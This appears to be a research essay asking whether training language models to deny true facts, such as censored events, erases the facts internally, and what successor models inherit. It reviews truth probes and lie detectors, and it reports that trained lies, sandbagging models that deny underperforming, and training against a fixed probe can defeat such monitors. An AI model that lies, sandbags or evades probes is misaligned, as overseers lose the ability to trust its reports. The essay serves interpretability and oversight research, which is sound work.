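# Do Enforced Public Falsehoods in AI Model Outputs Erode What Later Models Know?

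## What would it mean for a model to lose a fact it is trained to deny?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer can then train it to deny something true, by choice or because a government demands it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) examined downloadable models from Chinese developers that often refuse to answer, deflect or give false answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An enforced falsehood is any false claim that a developer trains a model to assert, including the denial of a true claim, whatever the model represents internally.

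People who ask such a model about the denied event get a wrong answer or none. The model may still hold the truth internally, though this is harder to establish. Later models may or may not retain it, because developers routinely build new models from the weights, answers and published text of old ones. Researchers have studied parts of this process separately, but no published study appears to follow one fact from a model that denies it to a measurement of what its successor holds internally.

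### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers the units compute as a text passes through the layers, so they change with every question. They carry the information the network has computed about that text so far.

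In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the network predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by giving it example conversations to imitate, or by rewarding some answers and penalising others. They increasingly use synthetic data for this stage, which is training text that a model wrote.

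Suppose that the fictional Ostrey Bridge fell into the river in 2019 and killed 43 people. Newspapers covered the collapse, engineers published an inquiry, the families put up a memorial, and a ferry took over the crossing for four years. Text about all of this goes into the pretraining data of a model, Model A. Model A learns about the collapse through changes to its weights that improve its predictions of this text, not through an entry in a database. It then gives a higher probability to "collapsed" after "In 2019 the Ostrey Bridge", and also to the text of the ferry timetable.

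Then a ministry orders the developer to make Model A deny the collapse. The developer uses denial training, which is further training that rewards or demonstrates denying a true claim. In this case, it consists of several thousand sample conversations in which the bridge is standing and has never collapsed. Afterwards, Model A answers that the bridge is standing. Because the training checked only the answers, it could have produced this result by erasing the model's record of the collapse, or by leaving the record intact and making a small adjustment late in the computation that turns it into a denial. In the second case, the collapse remains as latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds internally and can use or reveal under some conditions, whether or not it states it.

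### Why the answer is poor evidence

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that asking a model what it thinks is still the most common way to find out what it knows. The case against relying on this method goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. Some series of actions would let a thief take the diamond while a doctored feed still shows it in place. To predict that feed correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, even though nothing on the screen reveals it.

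Christiano and colleagues asked how to train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions from what the predictor represents. People can supply correct answers for easy cases and hope that the reporter will also answer hard ones honestly. But two different reporters fit the easy cases equally well. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into words, while a "human simulator" outputs what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only where people are fooled, and nobody can supply correct training answers for those cases.

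The Ostrey Bridge case is easier than the vault case in one way, because outsiders can check what happened. It is harder in another, because denial training penalises the honest reporter, while training in the vault case only fails to favour it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the gap between answers and internals into something one can calculate. Take a question about the bridge, and collect correct answers ("it collapsed", "it fell into the river") and plausible wrong ones ("it closed for repainting", "it reopened after widening", "nothing happened to it"). Pair every correct answer with every wrong one, and score each answer using some signal from the model. Knowledge of the fact is then

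K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs),

averaged over different wordings of the question. Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, so a signal that ranks five of them properly gives K = 0.83.

The signal can be external, such as the probability the model assigns to producing each answer, or internal, such as the score from a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when, across a set of facts, an internal signal yields a higher K than every external signal does, by more than chance would explain. After denial training, Model A might score 0.17 on the external measure and 1 on the internal one.

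They applied the definition to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on matters such as who wrote a book or married whom. Internal scores were on average 40% higher than external ones, ranging from 14% higher for one model to 57% for another. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Nobody had trained these models to deny these facts. A gap between what a model holds and what it outputs is therefore ordinary, and finding one in Model A would not by itself prove that denial training caused it.

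Behavioral tests show the same distinction in much larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested. Yet frontier models could not recall 25–33% of the facts without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know outright. For the bridge, a model may fail to supply the fact when asked directly but succeed when given the opening paragraph of a 2019 news story.

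A model whose answer disagrees with a probe of its internal states may not be lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) classified such disagreements in two small, older models. Most arose because the probe or the model had low confidence, or because each did better on different questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were common in only one of three datasets. Successful denial training should produce many such cases.

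### Refusing, denying, telling another story

The ministry's order leaves the developer some choice. Model A could refuse to answer ("I can't discuss the Ostrey Bridge"), deny the event ("There was no collapse"), or give an alternative history in which the bridge closed in 2019 for a planned replacement, 43 people died when an overloaded ferry sank nearby, and the memorial commemorates them. The alternative history is a coherent falsehood, meaning a false account that fits together and stays the same wherever it appears, unlike scattered errors. A developer can teach a model one through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on many model-written documents (such as news stories, timetables and obituaries) that all treat the claim as true.

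Training on each of these behaviours pushes the weights differently. A refusal makes no claim about the bridge, so it does not contradict the record. A flat denial contradicts one fact but leaves the related facts intact, and the inquiry, the memorial and the ferry are all still evidence of a collapse. The alternative history explains those related facts too. A network that encodes it will predict the new documents better than one that retains the old account, so training could plausibly displace the truth.

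Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this contrast on twelve recent events. For each event they prepared one set of false training answers under an instruction to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and another under a description of a world in which the falsehood was true and had consequences. They then stripped out the instructions and trained the same model separately on each set. To see what remained, they used a truth probe to compute what they call surviving belief:

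surviving belief = (mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of false statements) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated text.

A large positive value means the model still ranks the true version above the false one after training. The coherent story pushed the value below zero for most of the events, while the bare instruction had a weaker effect. In both conditions the models gave the false version when asked, so their answers alone would not have shown the difference.

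### Held but unsaid, held beside its contradiction, or absent

If Model A's denial is only a surface habit, the model still holds the fact but doesn't state it. A truth probe would still score "the bridge collapsed" above "the bridge is standing," and an unusual prompt may get the model to state the fact. Casademunt and colleagues infer something like this from their censored models' occasional correct answers.

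A model can also hold a fact alongside its contradiction. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on invented biographies, including those of 1,000 people who each had two incompatible life stories, such as attending different universities. They trained comparison models on one story per person. In GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, both models' predictions became more certain at the same pace through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the comparison model's predictions kept converging, while those of the model trained on conflicting stories became less certain as probability moved to the rival answer. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. This is tentative, and their attempts to switch a model from one answer to the other worked much less well for real people and events than for invented ones. A Model A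 that held both a fact and its denial might report the collapse or deny it, depending on how someone phrased the question.

The remaining possibility is that the fact is absent from the model, and the clearest examples are models that were never trained on it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model whose entire training text predates 1931. They measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, and found that the probability fell for events after the cutoff. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers describe a second world war as unlikely. No prompt can retrieve the war, because the model has no record of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that knowledge they had filtered out of pretraining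 was more than ten times as hard to restore by further training as knowledge that developers had suppressed afterwards.

A surviving belief below zero shows only that the model ranks the falsehood above the truth, which it may still store. A model with no record of the collapse might also infer it from the memorial, the ferry and the new bridge, which would hide the loss. Calderon and colleagues found that models could reach some facts they had not encoded, but only by reasoning. A fair test of loss would therefore compare Model A with a twin whose pretraining text never mentioned the collapse. If probes, prompts and a little retraining recover no more from Model A than from the twin, Model A has lost the fact.

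### From one model to the next

A lineage is a sequence of models, each trained partly on the output or weights of the one before. Here, "Model B" means the successor.

Model B may start from Model A's weights. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes this approach for a set of Southeast Asian language models, which were made by continuing the pretraining of two NVIDIA Nemotron 3 models on new text while trying to preserve their existing abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a recipe that mixes a small share of the original kind of text into the new. Models of up to 10 billion parameters learned the new material this way with almost no decline on the old. So Model B would most likely inherit both the denial and the latent record, and still hold the fact without stating it. New text about the bridge could leave both accounts in the model, and removing the fact would take training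 strong enough to overwrite the record. Much also depends on which copy of the weights the developer picks, since a copy saved before the denial training would contain the record of the collapse without the denial.

Distillation instead trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used techniques in the field and a main way of passing abilities from one model generation to the next. If Model B is the student, it receives Model A's denial without the activations behind it. A student whose own pretraining covered the 2019 newspapers could retain the fact without stating it, or retain both the fact and the denial. A student that learned about the bridge only from Model A's answers would not learn that it had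 collapsed. Copying probabilities might pass on slightly more, since even a thoroughly trained denial can leave a small probability on the word "collapsed".

However, teacher models can pass preferences and dispositions to student models through training data unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. Early results suggested that the teacher and student had to share their starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer without shared starting weights, even between models of different sizes and designs. These experiments concern traits, so they don't show whether a suppressed fact could be passed on the same way.

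Published text is the slowest and least controlled route. People paste Model A's answers into articles and web pages, and a later developer collects those pages for pretraining. What Model B learns then depends on how much fresh data still reports the collapse. Fresh data is text that comes from people and the world rather than from an earlier model in the lineage. As long as the newspaper archives remain in the training text, Model B will probably learn both versions. It will lose the fact only if the true reports disappear from that text or become too scarce for the network to learn from.

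Outsiders can rarely tell which route a given model took. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored developers' pretraining disclosures for 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria. The average score was 8.9. Only three met the criterion for describing which domains the text came from, and none met the one for giving outsiders access to the data. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six.

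The worry about published text has a human precedent. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (1993) that when people misstate their beliefs under social pressure, they impoverish public discussion and so distort what people privately know. Eventually, an idea that one generation treats as unthinkable becomes unthought for a later one. In the town beside the Ostrey Bridge, the adults of 2019 would remember the collapse but keep quiet about it, and their grandchildren would never learn of it. Unlike the grandchildren, who inherit no memories, a Model B that starts from Model A's weights may inherit knowledge of the collapse along with the instruction to deny it.

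## How can one tell what a model represents as true?

Finding out whether Model B inherited the collapse requires a measurement that does not depend on Model B's answers, usually a truth probe. Probes take little compute, and they work well enough on ordinary models that researchers have proposed them as lie detectors. They do much worse on models trained to say false things, such as Model A.

### From sentences to a direction

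To build a probe, a researcher collects several hundred short statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes. About half are true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half are false ("The city of Paris is in Japan"). The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the closing full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Middle layers tend to give the most accurate probes, according to *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026). In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each statement yields 4,096 numbers, which define a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If the true and false statements form separate clusters, the researcher estimates the direction from the false cluster to the true one, then scores new statements by how far along it their activations lie. Building and using the probe doesn't change the model's weights.

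The simplest estimate is the difference of means. After shifting all the points so that their overall average is zero, take the average of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average of the false ones, μ⁻, and compute

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x stands for the activations of the new statement. To compute θ · x, we multiply matching coordinates and add the results. The function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

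A logistic probe has almost the same form,

p(x) = σ(w · x + b),

but a computer finds the weights w and the offset b by adjusting them until they minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · x + b))) over the training statements, where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The penalty is large for statements on the wrong side of the boundary and small for those well inside the right one.

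Suppose a model had only two activations. Two true statements have activations (3, 2) and (1, 0), and two false ones have (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The average is (2, 1) for the true statements and (−2, −1) for the false ones, so the difference is θ = (4, 2). "The Ostrey Bridge collapsed in 2019" has activations (1, 1), so its score is 4 + 2 = 6 and p = 0.998. "The Ostrey Bridge has never collapsed" has activations (−1, 0.5), so its score is −4 + 1 = −3 and p = 0.05.

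A logistic probe fitted to the same four points turns towards (1, 0) as fitting continues, because the gap between the nearest true and false points is widest in that direction. With w = (2, 0) and b = 0, for example, it gives the two bridge statements 0.88 and 0.12, so it classifies them as the first probe did. But a statement at (−0.5, 2) gets 0.88 from the first probe and 0.27 from the second. Both probes separate the four training statements perfectly, so the training data can't be used to determine which probe classifies this statement correctly.

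Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the share of true–false pairs in which the true statement gets the higher score. Gekhman and colleagues count pairs the same way to compute K. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

### The case for a truth direction

The classic evidence that such directions exist comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied three LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the two larger models, the probes classified more than 95% of these statements correctly. Surface wording does not explain this result. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49 on the same transfer,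 compared with 0.97 for the published probes.

Transfer failed even between closely related statements, though. A probe fitted only to "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two phrasings. Probes generally transferred better when they were fitted to statements together with their opposites.

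Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting probable text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it would make the sentence false. In a set of negated statements about Spanish translations, probability and truth had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, while the truth probes transferred to them.

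Their strongest evidence came from changing the activations. They added the probe's direction to the activations of a false statement and measured how far the model moved towards labelling it true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic direction scored 0.33, although the two had similar accuracy as classifiers. High accuracy therefore does not show that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

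*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why learning to predict text would produce a truth direction. Accurate statements tend to appear alongside other accurate statements, so a network predicts the next sentence better if it tracks whether the text it is processing is accurate. In the paper's one-layer toy model, the network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. By the same logic, if a model were trained on a large and consistent body of text in which the bridge never fell, grouping that claim with the truths would help it predict the text.

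### How far one direction reaches

Later work has made the idea of a single truth direction harder to defend. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe fitted to any one kind worked on the others. It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model had answered a science question one way and then switched to match a user who claimed expertise. A probe fitted to all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

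Of these cases, sycophancy is the closest to Model A's, since the model replaces its usual answer with one that somebody wants. Post-training appears to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes fitted to the factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on them in the base model, before post-training, and 0.62 in the chat version.

Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. From layer 4 on, a probe fitted to simple statements about cities was almost perfect on statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. Probes could detect truth that depends on counting or arithmetic only in later layers. Telling the model to assess correctness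 also changed the truth direction itself.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, also found that probes fitted to single statements worked on short conversations that ended in a falsehood but did poorly when small talk followed the falsehood. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked about truth and lies restored much of the accuracy. Someone probing Model A about the bridge would do best to use plain statements, both affirmative and negated, and read them at a middle layer.

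### Answers, judgements and use

One can estimate what a model holds to be true without examining its internals. One can compare the probabilities it assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, ask it whether a claim is true, or check whether it uses the claim consistently, for instance by asking how people crossed the river in 2020 or why the town has a memorial. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, formalised this last method by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and testing whether it predicted responses to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models.

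These measures can contradict a probe. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model was asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. It assigned a probability of 0.70 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no", or 0.78 to "yes" if only those two answers are counted. The probe assigned a probability of 0.1 to "yes" being correct.

They call such a disagreement confabulation if the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, heterogeneity if the output and the probe each do better on different questions, and "deception" if both are confident and only the probe is right. They use quotation marks because they don't claim the model intends to deceive. In confabulation, the probe does better mainly because it is better calibrated, so its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. If Model A denied the collapse with 98% confidence and a probe gave the collapse a probability of 0.55,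 that would be confabulation and only weak evidence of a hidden record.

The probes' advantage over querying varied by dataset. For GPT-J, an older model, probing beat querying by 71.0% to 50.4% on one set of factual claims but only by 62.5% to 61.8% on a set of yes–no questions. On science questions, a weighted average of the two methods reached 90.5%, above the probe's 88.6%, so the answers contained information that the probe missed. Part of the probes' advantage came from the labelled examples used to fit them. When Liu and colleagues trained another model, GPT-2 XL, on correct answers, querying the trained model beat probing the original on two of the three datasets.

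Asking a model whether it lied works better for some models and kinds of lie than for others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had lied in a conversation. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. Training Gemma models on labelled examples raised the score to 0.95 for the kinds of lie in those examples, but only to 0.70–0.75 for new kinds. A developer who trains a model to deny the bridge collapse could also train it to deny having lied about the collapse.

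Consistency of use can mislead in the other direction, because a model can act as if it believes a claim while a probe shows little change in how it represents that claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to take on the characters of historical figures who accepted claims now known to be false. After the deepest form of character training, a 70-billion-parameter model defended such claims under challenge 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. On a truth probe, however, the claims had moved only 12% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

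### Lying on instruction and lying by training

Most of the favourable results for probes come from models that lie because a prompt tells them to, or that do not lie at all. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies a model has been trained to tell.

The prompted lies came from 31 downloadable models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each model first answered trivia questions under a neutral prompt. The questions it got right were then asked again with one of 64 instructions that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. Detectors generally did better on more capable models.

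For the trained lies, the researchers built 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One kind treats its user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies doing so. They first generated conversations under an instruction describing the behaviour, then trained the models on those conversations with the instruction removed.

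Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. They therefore kept only the responses in which the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, showed that belief. They also gave the models unrelated tasks in which the belief would matter, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the gender they had learned in 60% of these cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

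Three of the four detectors used activations or answer probabilities. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they did not flag. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
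| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The researchers refitted every detector to each trained model, so outdated probes cannot explain the fall. Part of the problem was the threshold for classifying a response as a lie. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger it, and that threshold was badly placed on the trained models. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less. The type of lie also mattered. The first and third detectors did poorly on the gender secret even when it came from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 there, so its fall on the trained versions looks like an effect of training.

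The fourth detector, a separate model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates how well the detector works, because the researchers had selected responses whose chain of thought revealed the belief. The detector would have little evidence to use if a model wrote no reasoning or had learned to keep the collapse out of it.

This is the most important probing result for enforced falsehoods, because those falsehoods are trained into the model. If a probe finds no trace of the collapse in Model A, the record may be gone, or the probe may have stopped working. Cooney and colleagues observed near-chance detection even where the hidden belief appeared in the model's own reasoning. They conclude that current detectors could help as one of several audit tools but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

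Their result may still overstate the problem for the bridge. Their models lied about their own conduct or their users, whereas Model A denies a public event that its pretraining text described many times. Their detectors classified answers as lies or honest replies, while a truth probe scores a statement that the researcher supplies. Earlier studies of models trained to lie are largely inconclusive, because Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

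### What a probe may track instead

A probe picks up whatever separates its two sets of training statements. When those statements are plain facts about cities, the true ones also tend to be more probable, fit better with the rest of the training text, and match what people commonly say. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says probes likely capture an overlap of the two. If the censored event is a bridge collapse, denial training makes the false statement "the bridge has never collapsed" the more probable answer, and after years of censored publishing it may also be what most people write. A probe that tracked either property would then indicate that the model no longer represented the truth, whether or not it did.

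von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, constructed tests in which truth and a rival property point in opposite directions. In one, the model sees a series of questions answered wrongly under a scoring rule that rewards falsehood, so a false answer becomes the more probable continuation. In another, a question asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A third describes a character who privately holds a false belief. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after they fitted it to elementary facts and added examples in which the right answer conflicts with an instruction. Some of the failures, then, came from the choice of training statements.

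Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated one such failure in a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either. In a model trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was fully recoverable, even though the first score would look like proof that the model had lost it. The game is much easier than the bridge case, because the prompt contains the fact and the second probe may have found a copy of it. But the result shows that a probe's design can produce a score far below chance. The data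 used to fit a probe for Model A should therefore include topics, other than the bridge, on which the expected answer and the truth differ.

Probe scores are also less certain for unfamiliar subjects. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, varied which statements counted as "not true" when fitting probes to 16 models. The boundary the probes drew between true and not true moved most when the change involved fact-like claims about things probably absent from the models' training data. If Model B's training data never mentioned the Ostrey Bridge, its probe score for the collapse would mean little on its own.

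### When the model changes under the probe

Further training can move a model's activations. If a probe is fitted before denial training and applied unchanged to later models in the lineage, its direction may therefore no longer line up with the truth.

In the two-dimensional example, the average true statement scores 10 and the average false one −10. Suppose that further training shifts every activation by (−2, −1). Every score drops by 10, so the average true statement now scores 0, where p = 0.5. The gap between true and false statements stays the same, so the shift would not affect surviving belief, which measures a difference. A rotation is worse because it changes the gap that the old probe measures. If the line from false to true turns by 60 degrees, the measured gap halves, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. At 90 degrees the measured gap is zero, and beyond that the old probe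 ranks falsehoods above truths, though a newly trained probe would still separate them as well as before.

Both kinds of movement occur in practice. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training that penalised whatever a fixed probe flagged as harmful moved harmful outputs across the probe's boundary until it flagged none, though harmful and harmless outputs stayed separable. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth direction of a 70-billion-parameter model turned by roughly 55 degrees (a cosine of about 0.58) after training that made the model broadly misaligned. Ordinary training may do less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on the main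 test set AUROC fell by no more than 0.011 and sometimes rose. However, those probes detected harmful requests rather than truth, and none of the successors was trained to deny a fact.

Fitting a new probe to each model would address this, but refitting can itself change the results. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a prompt on a single model, whose weights never changed. Probes refitted for each version gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent variation came from the refitting. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used refitted probes for their retrained models but also tested the misaligned ones with the original probe, which showed equal or larger changes. Agreement between a fixed and a refitted probe is better evidence than either result alone.

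Causal interventions test whether the model uses the direction at all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such interventions among five criteria for a valid truth probe, along with accuracy and generalisation. The results are mixed. Marks and Tegmark could make models treat false statements as true. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along most of their domain-specific directions slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter model's preference for correct answers, while their general direction slightly worsened it. For Model A, a researcher could add a truth direction while the model processes "the Ostrey Bridge collapsed" and see whether its later answers about the ferry change. A change would mean that the direction influences what the model does with the claim, but if the answers stayed the same, the record could still be stored in a way that the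 probe's direction does not affect.

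## Does training a model to deny a fact change its internal representation of that fact?

The most direct test is to train a model on false answers about facts it has already learned, then compare the model before and after. The experiments described here cover only this first step in the lineage, because none goes on to build a Model B. Answers often changed much more than the internal ranking of true and false statements did, and the internal change depended heavily on how the training data presented the falsehood.

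### Why the answer can change before the record does

Gradient descent trains a model by moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty for a wrong prediction. Suppose Model A chooses between two answers about the Ostrey Bridge, "collapsed" and "standing", by scoring each. If "collapsed" scores 4 points higher, its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4)), or 0.98. Denial training uses the penalty −log p(standing), whose slope with respect to the gap between the scores has size 1 − p(standing). That size falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.02 once "standing" leads by 4 points, and the example then has little further effect on the weights.

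The penalty depends only on the final gap, so a late adjustment that adds 8 points to "standing" lowers it as much as erasing the fact would. Once the model gives the answers the ministry wants, training puts little pressure on it to change anything else.

Older experiments on artificial tasks are consistent with this. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of training on a related task revived those capabilities.

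Ordinary post-training also tends to leave facts represented in the same places. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" through a model, replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling the statement true. They repeated this at every layer and word position to map which states affected the label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Internal states from the earlier model nearly always worked when transplanted into the later one, while transplants in the other direction often failed. Post-training had therefore developed new representations without disabling the old ones, but it was not designed to make the model contradict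 what it knew.

A model can even seem to forget facts that it still stores, which Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named spurious forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain it with a simple model of memory that maps a key (a subject and a question about it) to an answer. When the network trains on n new facts, the internal state h_a that it uses to recall an old fact changes at the rate

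rate of change of h_a = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

Here k_a is the key of the old fact and k_b the key of a new one, and their product measures how much they overlap. δ_b is the gradient of the error on the new fact. Keys for different subjects overlap only through shared features, such as the form of the question. If that overlap is α, each old state moves by roughly −α times the average error gradient, so all the old states move together. This common shift favours the new answers and hides the old ones, but it preserves the differences between the old facts, which are needed to recall them. Smaller movements specific to each fact accumulate more slowly and cause the lasting damage.

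Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of facts it already knew collapsed, recovered without any reminder, and then slowly declined. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers instead, recall never recovered by itself. In both cases, subtracting the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

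Denial training is a more severe case because the new answer concerns the same subject as the old one. The two keys overlap almost completely, so the update reaches the record of the collapse at nearly full strength instead of being scaled down by α. On this account, Model A's knowledge of other bridges is fairly safe, as is its knowledge of the ferry and the memorial, whose keys partly differ from the collapse's. The collapse itself is the most exposed fact in the network. The formula predicts how fast its internal state moves, but not whether anyone could still recover the fact afterwards. Testing that requires experiments on facts that the training data contradicts.

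### Training on wrong answers of increasing absurdity

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model give wrong answers to questions on school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A second model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For the question of where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer was Madrid, and a level 5 answer had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on each level separately, and on correct answers as a control.

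The researchers measured what the model retained in three ways, using questions that had not appeared in training. They collected its written answers, recorded the probability it gave each option in a multiple-choice question, and applied a truth probe. The multiple-choice options were the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and they rotated the letters so that position could not matter.

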